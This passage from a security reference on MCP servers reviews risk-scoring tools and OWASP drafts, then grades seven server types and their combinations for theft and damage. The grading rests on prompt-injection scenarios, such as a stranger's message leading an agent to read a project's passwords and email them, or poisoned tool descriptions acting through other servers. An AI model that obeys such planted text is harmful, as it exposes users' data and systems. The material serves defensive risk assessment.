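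Most of the popular tools that Shi and colleagues examined had no annotations. A host that strictly followed the specification's cautious defaults would treat all of these tools as destructive and open to the outside, and would prompt the user to approve nearly everything. Hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. The maintainers reported in March 2026 that no client showed annotations in its approval prompts. The closest thing to a working filter was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on.

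Five proposals for new annotations were open at that time. One, by GitHub and OpenAI, would label trust and sensitivity, roughly the information that is missing. Even with such labels, the maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing for anything that needs a guarantee.

### Scores calculated from a server's code

Automatic scoring would suit users who cannot judge a server themselves. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, scored 222 Python servers that each had more than 100 stars on GitHub. Their program searched the code for known kinds of weakness and looked each one up in two public catalogues from MITRE, the organization that runs the CVE system. One catalogue covers weaknesses and the other covers attack patterns. The risk of a weakness is a product of five catalogue values:

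Risk = (likelihood of attack × likelihood of exploit × ways of introducing the weakness) × (typical severity × number of consequences)

The program then scales the result to a maximum of 100. To score a whole server, it takes a form of average that gives extra weight to the worst findings, then multiplies it by log₁₀(N + 1), where N is the number of findings. The score therefore rises slowly as the number of findings grows. Nine findings with a risk of 33.3 each would give 33.3 × 1 = 33.3, and 99 such findings would give 33.3 × 2 = 66.6.

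The program found at least one weakness in 191 servers (86.0%). It rated 47.6% of these as high risk and 18.3% as very high. These ratings are relative because the last step rescales each score against the lowest and highest in the sample. A "very high" rating means that a server scored near the top of the sample, but it doesn't indicate a specific amount of harm.

Two parts of the formula are hard to justify. It counts the ways programmers can introduce a weakness, but having more of them does not make the weakness easier to exploit. It also counts the types of consequence without considering how serious each one is, so several minor consequences can outweigh one disaster.

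With these choices, SQL injection scores 83.3 and path traversal 33.3. Missing authentication, the kind of fault behind Pinot's CVSS score of 10.0, scores only 25.0. The confused-deputy weakness, which Kumar and colleagues associate with prompt injection, scores 5.0. They acknowledge that its real risk depends on the tools and data within reach, which the catalogues cannot capture. Their method can help a developer decide which code to review first, but it is little help in deciding whether to connect an email server.

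A second program, mcp-sec-audit, scores what a server can do. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes how it looks for abilities such as writing files or running commands and adds up their weights. In a test on 491 examples of tool poisoning, it detected something in 74.7% of them, but rated 92.3% of the 491 as low risk and none above medium. A poisoned description can do damage through another server's tools, so a score based only on the poisoned server's own abilities will often be low.

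They also tested nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The program could not analyse JavaScript, so its code scan gave the seven JavaScript servers a score of 0.0. That score could mislead a user in the same way as Strobes' 0.0 for the filesystem flaw. Running the servers in a sandbox gave five of the seven the same score, 60.7, although their faults ranged from hidden instructions to outdated packages.

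OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a draft MCP Top 10 in 2025 that names categories of risk such as tool poisoning, exposed tokens and command injection. It is a useful checklist, but it doesn't rate how severe each risk is in a particular installation. OWASP's draft scoring system for AI agents, AIVSS, starts from a CVSS score and adds factors such as the agent's autonomy and its access to tools. This addresses a gap in CVSS, but when there is no flaw with a base score, someone has to invent one before using AIVSS.

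### Grading the seven types, alone and together

Users choosing servers need a way to compare them that doesn't depend on CVE numbers. The grades below are this reference's own judgments, based on the incidents in earlier sections. They are not measurements and do not come from a published scheme.

The severity ratings are based on common but fairly generous permissions. The filesystem server can write to one project folder and runs without a container. The code-hosting token covers all the user's repositories. The collaboration server is connected to a customer portal, the database account can change live data, the email server can send, and the browser is logged in to several accounts.

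Untrusted input is rated high if almost any stranger can put text in front of the agent, and medium if the stranger needs an opening such as a form or a shared file. The outward channel is rated high if the agent can easily send text to an attacker, and medium if this requires a table or document that the attacker can read. The column on undoing covers only changes, since nobody can take back leaked data.

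The grades in the last two columns, theft and damage, are derived from the other columns. Theft requires hostile text, private data and a way to send that data out, so its grade is the lowest of those three grades. Damage requires hostile text and the power to change something, so its grade is the lower of those two.

| Type | Untrusted input | Private data | Power to change | Outward channel | Undoing changes | Theft | Damage |
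|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | Medium | Medium | High | Low | Hard without a backup | Low | Medium |
| Code hosting | High | High | High | High | Mostly easy, from the project's history | High | High |
| Collaboration | High | High | Medium | High | Possible, but colleagues may have acted on a message | High | Medium |
| Cloud storage | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Mostly easy, from earlier versions | Medium | Medium |
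| Database | Medium | High | High | Medium | Hard without a backup | Medium | Medium |
| Email | High | High | Medium | High | Impossible for sent mail | High | Medium |
| Browser automation | High | High | High | High | Often hard, as with purchases | High | High |
| All seven in one session | High | High | High | High | As hard as the hardest part | High | High |

To grade a session, the user takes the highest grade in each of the first four columns and then regrades theft and damage. The filesystem server's grades change most, because alone it has almost no way to send anything out. In a session with the other six, a message from a stranger can lead the agent to read a project's passwords and email them.

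Smaller sessions are more informative, because two cautious choices can add up to a worse one.

| Session | Untrusted input | Private data | Power to change | Outward channel | Theft | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filesystem alone | Medium | Medium | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Browser without logins, alone | High | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Both together | High | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
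| Filesystem, cloud storage and database | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The browser server brings in text from any stranger, and an attacker can use that text to steal or change files through the filesystem server. Combining three servers that can be reached only with a particular kind of access is less harmful than combining these two, even though the three contain more private data. A user who needs all seven types could keep those three in one session and run the others outside it.

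The grades depend heavily on the assumed permissions. If the database account is read-only and limited to the columns a task requires, the database's grade for power to change falls to low, and its grade for private data may as well. An email server that can only write drafts has a weaker outward channel, provided a person reads each draft before sending it.

Taking the highest grade in each column can also miss abilities that neither server has alone, such as the code execution that combining the Git and filesystem servers allowed. Users should therefore grade any pair high for damage if one server writes files and the other acts on them, whatever each server's own grade.

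The grades cover only attacks that pass through the agent. They exclude packages like postmark-mcp, which can copy mail in a session that otherwise looks safe, and direct calls to an unprotected Pinot server, which a stranger can make without a session.
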